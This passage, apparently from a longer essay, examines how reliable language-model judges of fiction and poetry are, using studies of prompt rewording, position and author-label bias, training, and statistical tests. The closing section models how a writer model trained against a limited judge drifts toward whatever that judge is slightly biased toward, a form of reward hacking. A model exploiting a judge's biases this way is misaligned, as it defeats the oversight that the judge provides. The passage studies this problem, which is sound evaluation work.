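Human experts can be much less consistent than a model whose answers to an identical question disagree eight times in a hundred. Readers are hard to test this way because they remember a story they have just judged. Wine tasters are easier to test because they can be served the same wine twice.

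Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed four years of tastings by panels of four expert judges. Each panel received 30 wines, including some triplicates poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% of them kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

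In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested that to be called an expert, a judge should agree with himself at a weighted kappa of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Weighted kappa measures agreement, discounting what chance would produce and giving partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either of the two studies Hodgson considered met this standard.

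In *JudgeSense*, half of the models reached 0.82 or more when rating the same summaries for coherence, even though the instructions had changed between the two ratings. The comparison is loose because near misses may be counted differently in the two figures, and wine gets harder to judge after many glasses, a problem that doesn't arise with summaries. It still suggests that a language-model judge needn't be less steady than a human expert. Hodgson's tasters were inconsistent even without any rewording, so their results are a baseline for the 8 in the invented example, not for the 20.

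### No wording wins

A human comparison for the 20 would need people who had judged under reworded instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) recruited ten such people for *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a project at the freelancing company Upwork. The team also gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt and had them assess dialogues, summaries and answers to questions. People who compared the wordings in pairs mostly agreed that they set the same task.

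The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When models judged the same items five times with an identical prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 by the average the researchers emphasise, or 0.40 by another average in the same paper. For the ten people, working with the same rewordings, kappa was 0.80, although a closely related measure gives 0.63. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but on these figures the models were clearly less stable than the people.

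The models' agreement was generally higher on whether an answer was correct or followed from its evidence than on open-ended quality, where it averaged 0.28. That is a bad sign for literary judging, which is extremely open-ended.

Three of the datasets came with human ratings, so Subasic and colleagues could check which wording brought the models' ratings closest to people's. The fifth wording did best on two datasets and the fourth on the other, but the best wording's correlation with human ratings was never more than 0.02 above the original prompt's. They call this a lottery, though it may mean that the wordings were about equally good on average and chance decided which came first. Either way, a developer can't tell in advance which wording to trust on a particular item, because prompts that agree equally well with people overall can still disagree with each other about individual texts.

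Prompt wording can also change how a judge ranks models. When a judge ranked four models under the different prompts, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons on a test of factual answers and in none on one of the dialogue tests. Each ranking used 100 samples per task, so models with close scores could easily swap places.

Subasic and colleagues recommend asking the same question in several wordings and accepting a verdict only if more than half of the wordings produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.63, from 0.44 for the best single wording. But on questions with more than two possible answers, about 41% of items had no majority verdict, and part of the improvement may come from leaving out these difficult items.

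### Short Persian texts

Neither of these projects was designed to test judges of fiction or poetry. The nearest literary evidence comes from *CLIN*, where Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had models score 200 short Persian texts, many of them a single sentence. In one, translated into English, a memory is "the flag of peace, amidst the riot of all these thoughts". People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

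The judges scored several qualities from 1 to 3. Originality had its usual meaning, "fluency" meant the variety of ideas in the text, and "elaboration" meant how fully the text developed them. For each quality the researchers took one of the best judges, changed how they put the questions, and correlated the new scores with the old ones:

| Quality | Judge | Questions asked together | Questions reworded |
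|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Claude's scores on the reworded questions about fluency and elaboration agreed with its earlier scores about as well as an average model's scores agreed with those of human readers (correlations of 0.30 to 0.36). That is a poor result if the new questions meant the same as the old ones.

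There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Modarres and colleagues don't report how well the scores agreed when they repeated the questions unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the new wording. On a three-point scale, most texts share a score with many others, and a few one-point changes can lower a correlation a lot. It is also unclear how many ideas a one-sentence text contains, so a reader could reasonably count them differently when the question is reworded. Finally, the researchers say they reworded the questions, but a caption calls the condition "paraphrased input", which could mean they reworded the texts. In that case, Brooks would have expected the scores to change.

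### Swapping the order

Position preference is easier to test, because swapping two stories changes neither the stories nor the question. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, uses the swap as an invariance test. A stable judge should change its A verdicts to B, change its B verdicts to A, and keep its ties. Eight models failed to do so 31.4% of the time on average, and the best failed 24.4% of the time.

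In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose one summary each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot, first or second, both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Random choices would give 50%, so DeepSeek-V3.1's rate could come from random choices, a strong bias toward one slot, or a mixture of the two.

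Counting how often the judge picked each position can separate these explanations. A judge guessing at random would pick the first position in both orders about as often as the second in both orders. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, at 68 and 38.

Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal whether the order affects the verdict. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used a model to compare video edits, some by people and some by AI systems. The model chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second, yet repeated runs in a single order were highly consistent.

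Order matters in literary tasks too, and not only for the OLMo-2 judges that mostly answered A. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), a project on translating puns, found that the order of the candidates influenced the judges' selections even after the researchers had randomised it. This is to be expected, because randomising stops any one translator from always getting the favoured position, but the verdict on each pun still depends partly on the order in which its translations appeared.

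Scoring stories one at a time doesn't remove the effect entirely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a judge choosing a score from a list is answering a multiple-choice question. Across six judges, the order of the scores affected the result, with some favouring the first option and others the last. The order of the criteria in the prompt also mattered.

I don't think any taste could justify preferring a story because it came first. But a judge that has to choose between two stories it rates equally good must break the tie somehow. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier work on twelve judges in which position preference was strongest when the candidates were close in quality. So a judge may prefer a position when texts are nearly equal and still have good judgment. Choosing by position is stronger evidence of incapacity when one text is plainly worse, for instance because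 someone has scrambled it.

### Changing the author's name

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same dull anecdote about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took thirty of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 models which of the two versions better matched the intended style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the right names and some saw them swapped. These are the shares that chose GPT-4's version:

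| Judges | No names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names moved people by 13.7 percentage points and models by 34.3, in both cases towards whichever text carried the human name. Haverals and Martin also give the effects as Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ on a scale that treats differences near 0% or 100% as larger:

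$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

It was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models, and every one of the 13 models had a larger effect than the people did.

The pattern was the same with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. The effect also extended beyond GPT-4's prose. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

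The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In the science-fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the labels were correct and dismissed the same words as excessive when they were swapped. The second experiment produced 5,846 pairs of explanations, each from one model discussing the same two texts under both sets of labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Some of those changes must be noise, since models in the first experiment didn't always repeat their own verdicts. But noise wouldn't explain why, when a model changed which text an argument favoured, it changed to the one with the human label at least 85% of the time on each of six criteria.

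One of the thirty exercises is a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". Wright's translation contains no "e", while GPT-4's version contains nine. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with the correct names and in 23 of 36 with the names swapped. People chose it less often with the names swapped (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31), but with so few people that could be chance.

This is the clearest sign in the experiment that some judges hadn't perceived the text. A language model reads tokens, not letters, so it may be unable to find the nine e's. If so, trusting the author's name is a reasonable guess, much as someone who couldn't scan Ottoman verse might trust a famous poet to have kept the metre. A judge that could see the e's wouldn't need to guess. GPT-4o Mini defended its choice of GPT-4's version by crediting it with "effectively omitting the letter 'e'", which is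 false regardless of who wrote it.

### Is the author irrelevant?

Many of the other changes of verdict are easier to defend. In a 1946 essay, the critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued against judging a poem by its author's intentions, and Roland Barthes later argued in "The Death of the Author" against interpreting a text through its author. A reader of their school should ignore the labels, but many other readers would not. Someone who reads a poem about the death of a child may take it as testimony, and may care less for it after learning that a model wrote it. That reader has missed nothing in the poem. Borges's narrator even admires Menard's *Quixote* more than Cervantes's.

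Changing the author is therefore an invariance test only if authorship can't affect the answer, as when the question is which text contains an "e" rather than which poem is better or more moving. Haverals and Martin's question about style falls in between. Authorship has no obvious bearing on whether a passage sounds like science fiction, but some readers would say it affects whether a dialect is authentic.

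In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) asked both kinds of question. ChatGPT wrote three stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, and four models filled in 3,600 questionnaires about them. The prompts attributed each story to a person, an AI or both together. The average rating for "beautiful" was 5.34 out of 7 when the stated author was human and 4.92 when it was an AI. When asked whether the story could win a literary prize, the models averaged 3.09 out of 5 for a stated human author and 2.35 for an AI.

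The prize question is a poor test of bias because a real jury might well refuse a prize to a machine, so the lower figure may just be a good forecast. The difference in judged beauty is harder to explain without bias, but someone who admires human craft could still defend it.

The label made little difference when the models were asked about the content of the stories. They found violence 33.0% of the time under the human label and 30.7% under the AI label, and discrimination over physical appearance 65.0% and 62.0% of the time. As far as these questions can show, the models found much the same things in the stories under either label but valued them differently. That looks like a prejudice or a taste rather than a failure to read. However, the content questions allowed only yes or no answers, which could hide a small shift.

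A developer who only wants stable verdicts can leave the author's name out of the prompt, but this won't guarantee that the judge is neutral about AI writing. When given no names, the models in Haverals and Martin's second experiment chose the AI version over Queneau's 54.5% of the time.

### Consistent and wrong

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered A every time looked perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and now show each of these pairs in both orders. A judge that always answers A is now right half the time, but its consistency score is still 1.0 because rewording the question never changes its answer. They intend this, because the score measures only whether the verdict is stable.

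Stable ratings can still be inaccurate. On coherence, a judge that gave every summary a 4 would never change a rating, whatever the wording, and would match the human experts 34.8% of the time. The best of the 25 models matched them 45.2% of the time.

The order test would catch the judge that always answers A, but some bad judges would pass all three tests. A judge that always chose the longer story would give the same verdict whatever the wording of the question, the order of the stories or the name on the page. So would a judge that always chose the weeping keys because it had never connected them to the locked piano.

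## What does passing or failing these tests show about the judge?

Suppose a judge praises a story for its consistency even though a character plays a locked piano. The judge may be unable to connect the lock with the playing, in which case the ability is absent. It may detect the contradiction while reading but not reflect it in its verdict, in which case the ability is present but unexpressed. Or it may take "consistent" to mean that the prose keeps one tone, and judge the tone correctly, in which case the ability is misdirected.

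Zephyr's SFT judge, which chose scrambled stories as the more creative ones, probably has a misdirected ability. Some models' hidden states separated the two versions of Mary's lunch better than their ratings did, so those models may have an ability that their ratings don't express. A judge that can't find the letter "e" in a passage is the most likely to lack an ability altogether, though even it might find the e's if told to spell out each word first.

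### Telling the three apart

Researchers have four main ways to find out which explanation is right. This is roughly what one would expect from each:

| What researchers do | Ability absent | Ability unexpressed | Ability misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the hidden states | Finds nothing | Finds the fault | Finds the fault |
| Reword the criterion | Judge still fails | Judge may still fail | Judge passes |
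| Show a few solved examples | Judge still fails | Judge may pass | Judge probably passes |
| Fine-tune on many examples | Slow progress or none | Fast progress | Fast progress |

None of these checks is conclusive. A probe that succeeds may have detected surprise rather than contradiction, as de Langis and colleagues warn, and one that fails may have looked for the information in the wrong form. Rewording the question is the easiest check, but the new question mustn't give the answer away. For example, "Does anyone play an instrument that is locked?" points the judge to the contradiction, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the judge could have found it unaided.

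A handful of examples is too few to teach a model to read fiction, so a large improvement after seeing them suggests that the model already had the ability. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a benchmark of 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The model's average accuracy rose from 40.9% without examples to 54.3% with five, and further examples didn't help.

One of the five datasets in the average pairs passages by people with passages by language models, with the human passage as the right answer. GPT-4o got 7.5% of these pairs right. Guessing would get about half right, so it could evidently tell the passages apart and preferred the machine's. After five examples, it got 39.5% right. The examples seem to have changed its preference, since it had little left to learn about telling them apart.

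Fine-tuning is the most powerful of the four checks and the most ambiguous, because a model that improves after thousands of examples may have learned the ability from them, and one that doesn't improve may have had the wrong training. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the same collection of edited paragraphs. It reached 47.9% on the benchmark when they trained it to score single paragraphs, and 70.2% when they trained it to choose between two paragraphs and included written reasons in the training material. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

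### How far training helps

*LitBench*, the benchmark of Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026, is the clearest measurement of what training adds. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, all posted in 2023 or later, while the training stories are older. The stories average 550 words, and upvotes again decide the winner. These are the shares of pairs in which each judge chose the winner:

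| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1% |
| Trained judge that writes reasons first | 72% |
| Trained judge that only names the winner | 78% |
| Trained reward model (Llama 8B) | 78% |

"Untrained" here means not specially trained on such pairs. After at most a day of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from barely better than guessing to better than Claude. Fein and colleagues also found that trained judges that only named the winner did about as well at 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as at larger sizes. If training had mainly brought out an ability to read subtly, we would expect larger models to gain more from it.

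The judges may have learned the taste of Reddit voters instead. To see what voters preferred, the researchers reduced each pair to 32 interpretable features and fitted a simple weighted sum to them. It predicted 61.2% of the winners, more than the untrained Llama did by reading the stories. Voters tended to favour a protagonist's inner thoughts and stories that refer to themselves as stories, and to mark down sustained first-person narration, which is a matter of taste rather than discernment.

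Later judges have done slightly better. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% on the same benchmark for a trained judge that critiques the two texts as it compares them, which suggests that written reasoning needn't reduce accuracy. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two general-purpose judges partly by rewarding critiques that covered the points a human critic would raise. Their accuracy on *LitBench* rose from 62.8% to 65.7% and from 67.0% to 69.6%, whereas training the same models only to imitate human critiques lowered it to 60.5% and 63.8%. A correct choice is weak evidence of good reading, because there are only two answers to choose from. In the same project, on a general test set, 26% of one judge's correct verdicts came with a critique that missed at least half of the human critic's main arguments. Rewarding the critiques reduced this to 17%.

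A score of 78% may be better than it looks, because some stories win votes by luck. Suppose 15% of the pairs have the wrong winner, a figure invented for the sake of the example. If the judge picks the story that readers really like better with probability $t$, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the votes, its measured accuracy will be

$$a = 0.85\,t + 0.15\,(1-t).$$

An accuracy of 78% then gives $t = 0.90$. No one knows the true share of wrong labels, so we can't tell how close these judges are to the ceiling.

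### Training on experts' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a different teacher. They took about a thousand paragraphs by language models that professional writers had edited, and trained reward models to score the edited version above the draft. The best of them was much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its accuracy on their five datasets appears below beside two untrained judges and the *LitBench* reward model, which Fein and colleagues tried on the same data:

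| Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI passages | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Long stories, some by AI | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| AI drafts and experts' edits | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Admired authors and their imitators | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Crowd votes on AI answers | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
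| Average | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 53.1% |

The model trained on expert edits beats o3 by ten points on average, but most of that lead comes from the top row, where a judge only has to recognise AI prose. A commercial AI detector scored 100% there. Without that row, the expert-edit model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. In the fourth row, the only one in which people wrote both passages, the expert-edit model did no better than o3.

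Training also transfers poorly. The Reddit judge is close to chance in four of the five rows. The expert-edit model does as badly on the test by Xia and colleagues, where it picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time and guessing would give 25%. Fein and colleagues had their reward model pick the best and worst of 64 new AI stories for each prompt, and crowd readers agreed with it about which was better 56.4% of the time.

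Xia and colleagues trained their own judge, and its accuracy on their test rose from 53.5% to 75.0%. The best judge without such training, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. But language models had voted on most of the right answers in that test, and a language model had chosen the winner in roughly half of the 100,000 training pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning to predict other language models' choices.

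So a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that a judge has become more perceptive. The evidence would be stronger if a judge trained on one group's preferences also got better at noticing things, such as a planted contradiction, that don't affect that group's choices.

No one seems to have published results on these benchmarks for the leading models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 both date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. More recently, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and found that one text is enough. A judge built on such a model can probably detect AI-typical style, but this result doesn't show whether it ranks stories well.

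### Does an ability matter if the verdict ignores it?

Leaderboards and training procedures use only the letter or number that the judge outputs. If the judge gives an incoherent story 9 out of 10, a writer trained on that score learns that incoherence is fine, whatever the judge's hidden states contained. The hidden states can't simply replace the score, because the probes for Mary's cheeseburger relied on researchers who already knew where the problem was, and someone who knows that has little need for a judge.

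An unexpressed ability is much easier to fix than an absent one. The fix may be as simple as changing "creative" to "better" in the question. Someone who wrongly thinks the ability is missing may buy a larger model or give up on automatic judging, when a different question or a few hours of training would have been enough. Also, if one judge, asked in one way, can't tell a story from word salad, that doesn't show that small language models in general can't.

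The sceptics are right that a hidden ability gives no reason to trust the verdicts a judge has already given. It does matter for deciding what to do next. It should also make people more careful about good results, because a judge that shows an ability under one wording may lose it under another. If the developers tested the judge with the word "better" and the product uses "creative", passing the test is very little evidence that the product's verdicts can be trusted.

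### Forty-eight out of sixty

Nik Khah and Bahreini set the pass mark for scrambled stories at 80%, or 48 of 60 pairs. A judge that gets exactly 48 right might not be right 80% of the time in the long run, because another 60 stories could have been slightly easier or harder. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate about 95% of the time.

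The Wilson interval finds this range by trying out every possible true rate $p$. If the judge's true rate were $p$, its score over $n$ pairs would vary around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The interval keeps every $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ is no more than 1.96 standard deviations away:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the two ends:

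$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 60$, the interval is centred at 0.782 and extends 0.100 on each side, so it runs from about 68% to 88%. The centre is slightly below 80% because the formula pulls every result a little towards one half. This is most useful for extreme results. For example, OLMo-2's base model preferred the intact story in all 60 pairs when asked which was better. The simpler textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty after only 60 pairs, while Wilson's runs from 94% to 100%.

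An interval from 68% to 88% clearly rules out guessing. It is too wide for fine comparisons, so a judge with 48 right and another with 43 may well be equally good. Narrowing the interval to about 3 points either way at this level of accuracy takes nearly 700 pairs. *LitBench* has 2,480, so its 5-point gap between Claude and the trained judges is very unlikely to be luck.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Nik Khah and Bahreini's 60 pairs came from ten prompts with six stories each, and a judge that struggles with one story about a last phone call may struggle with the other five. If the 60 pairs were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the interval would be about 58% to 92%.

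### Both orders and several wordings

Showing each pair in both orders exactly cancels a preference for one slot, while shuffling the positions at random cancels it only on average. Using both orders doesn't double the evidence, though, because $n$ is still 60 when the judge reads the same 60 pairs twice.

A judge's average score across the two orders can hide how it fails. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. One is right in both orders on 80% of the pairs and wrong in both orders on the rest. It consistently prefers the damaged copy in one pair out of five, and someone should read those pairs to find out why. The other judge is right in both orders on 60% of the pairs, and on the remaining 40% it contradicts itself by always choosing the first text. It never prefers a damaged copy in both orders, and may only be unable to decide.

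A test result also depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompt designs on a non-literary task, using models from this year. GPT-5.6 Terra was right 99.6% of the time with the basic prompt and 83.5% with the long one. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 99.6% to 82.3%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 94.8% to 98.0%. A tester who used only the long prompt would have ranked Gemini far above the other two models, although both were more accurate than Gemini with the basic prompt.

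How to combine results from different wordings depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is whether the judge lacks an ability, its best result matters most, because a single real pass under any sensible wording would refute the claim that it does. To show that a judge is reliable enough to use safely, the tester needs it to pass under the wording used in practice, and preferably under similar wordings too, so the worst result among these matters more. De Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 versions of their prompt, which gives an estimate of how a judge will perform under a typical wording.

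A judge's best score across several prompt wordings can overstate its ability. A judge that guesses at random on 60 pairs under each of ten wordings will get a best score of about 60% on average. Choosing the wording on one set of pairs and reporting the score on another avoids this problem. Fein and colleagues chose their prompts on 500 pairs from the training data before using the test set.

### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

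All these percentages require a right answer for each pair, but the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index does not. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed it in 2003 for experts such as doctors and auditors, whose judgments often can't be checked against a right answer. They reasoned that an expert has to respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it is repeated. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a judge that gives every story a 7 is perfectly consistent, and one that picks numbers at random often gives different stories different scores.

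The index divides discrimination by inconsistency. If a judge scores $n$ stories $k$ times each, with $x_{ij}$ the $j$-th score of story $i$, $\bar x_i$ that story's mean and $\bar x$ the mean of all the scores, then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\dfrac{k}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_i (\bar x_i - \bar x)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(k-1)}\displaystyle\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar x_i)^2}.$$

Here are two invented judges that each score three stories twice:

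| Story | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse | 8, 8 | 6, 8 |
| The divorce | 5, 7 | 7, 7 |
| The clockmaker | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |

Judge A's means are 8, 6 and 4, and its overall mean is 6, so its discrimination is $\tfrac22(4+0+4) = 8$. Its two scores for the lighthouse story agree, and its two scores for each of the other stories differ by 2, so its inconsistency is $\tfrac13(0+2+2) = 1.33$ and its index is 6. Judge B has the same inconsistency, but its means are 7, 7 and 6, so its discrimination is only 0.67 and its index is 0.5. With many stories, a judge that scored at random would get an index of about 1. Three stories are far too few to say much about B, but its opinion of the clockmaker story is not worth acting on.

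The index tracks skill in some tasks where the right answer is known. When twelve experienced golfers putted at targets, their ranking by the index, which used only how far each ball rolled, had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. It has failed in other tasks. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. Index scores did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience.

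The method needs some changes for language models. At temperature zero, a judge may give identical scores to an identical prompt, which makes the inconsistency zero and the index infinite. Asking about each story again in different words gives a more meaningful measure of inconsistency. For the Llama judge that gave a hundred AI stories full marks for originality, the index would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

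A more serious problem is that the index doesn't show what the judge is responding to. A program that counted words would separate the three stories perfectly and never contradict itself. Matching the stories for length would rule out that program, but not one that counted metaphors. A high index therefore shows only that the judge responds consistently to some feature of the stories, although a low index is still evidence against the judge.

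### Ever slighter damage

Direction tests let the tester control both the kind and the size of the damage the judge has to notice. The tester can start with a badly damaged story and reduce the damage until the judge can no longer reliably choose the original. Psychologists measure hearing in a similar way, by playing quieter and quieter tones until the listener can't tell them from silence.

If a judge detects damage of size $d$ in a share $F(d)$ of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will choose the original with probability

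$$P(d) = F(d) + \tfrac12\big[1 - F(d)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 F(d).$$

A common choice of threshold is the damage at which $P$ reaches 75%, where the judge detects half of the cases. Suppose that an editor has improved a set of stories with eight edits each, and the researchers undo one, two, four or all eight. The question is which version has the better rhythm, and every edit concerned the rhythm. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

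| Edits undone | Judge chooses the edited version | Expert readers choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 57% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% |
| 8 | 94% | 98% |

The judge's threshold is four edits and the experts' is two. Comparing thresholds is more practical than comparing single rows, because distinguishing 52% from guessing would take about 2,400 pairs. It is also more informative than a pass or a fail, because it shows that this judge could screen out bad drafts but shouldn't choose between an editor's last two versions.

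Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similar test on their reward model. They undid all the experts' edits to a set of paragraphs, about eight per paragraph, and restored them one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the model had trained only on drafts and finished versions. In a separate experiment, professional writers compared texts that the model had scored. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. So the model responds to differences so small that an individual expert would prefer the higher-scoring text only slightly more often than chance.

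That may mean the judge is more sensitive than a single expert, or that it has learned to detect the habits of the editors who supplied its training data. Testing it on paragraphs edited by a different group of writers, including some who dislike the first group's style, would help to tell which.

The experts have to take the same test and answer the same question, because their agreement sets the standard for the judge. That agreement is often modest. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports figures from an earlier experiment in which experts gave 48 stories a pass or a fail on points of craft. Their kappa was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for pacing and 0.66 for theme. If half the stories had passed, a kappa of 0.27 would mean that two experts agreed on about 64% of them, and 0.66 that they agreed on 83%. A judge that disagrees with one expert about coherence a third of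 the time is therefore doing about as well as another expert. Experts should agree more than that on damage tests that ask a specific question. If they don't, the damage was probably a matter of taste.

### Two excellent stories

A judge that can't tell a story from its scrambled words, when given the question it will be asked in use, can't be relied on to rank stories with that question. Passing the test is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, since recognizing scrambled text takes only a sense of which word is likely to come next.

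*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs of texts, among them fiction, poetry and scripts. The texts have no grammatical or factual errors and the pairs are matched in length, so a judge can't pass by spotting broken sentences or choosing the longer text. Professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a pair counts only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. But language models wrote all of the texts, so these pairs test whether a judge can rank competent work, not whether it can rank the best.

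One experiment hints at how well a judge can rank better writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained their reward model with two new groups of human paragraphs. They scored paragraphs by five award-winning authors at 10 and paragraphs that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines at 7.5. On other passages, the retrained model gave the award-winners a median of 8.9 and students imitating them 8.6, while the language models' medians were about 7 at best. It easily separated trained writers from language models but hardly separated the two groups of trained writers, although its training had set them 2.5 points apart. The students may have imitated the award-winners very well. If they didn't, the judge has trouble telling good writing from excellent writing, which it would need to do to supervise excellent writing.

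This matters most when the writer is better than the judge. Suppose a judge perceives the quality $q$ of a story only up to a limit $c$, and also has a slight bias $b$ towards something irrelevant, such as an extra metaphor. Its reward is

$$r(x) = \min\big(q(x),\,c\big) + b(x).$$

While the writer is weak, better stories get higher rewards. Once every story is above $c$, the rewards differ only because of the bias. The training procedure in *POLARIS*, which measures each reward against its group's mean and spread, would then magnify the bias. Suppose five excellent stories get 92, 92, 92, 92 and 93, and the last got its extra point for a metaphor. The mean is 92.2 and the spread is 0.4, so the story with the metaphor gets an advantage of $+2$ and the others get $-0.5$ each. Because dividing by the spread hides how small the one-point gap was, the procedure pushes the writer towards metaphors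 as hard as it once pushed it towards coherence.

Graded damage can still test such a judge, even if nobody available writes as well as the model it supervises, because spoiling an excellent story is much easier than writing one. An editor can take the model's best work, cut the sentence that prepares the ending or flatten one line of dialogue, and ask the judge which version prepares its ending better or sounds more like speech. If the judge misses damage that good readers notice, it isn't fit to supervise the model. If it catches all the damage, it has shown that it can detect the merits people know how to remove, but a model that writes better than any of its readers may have other merits that this test doesn't cover.
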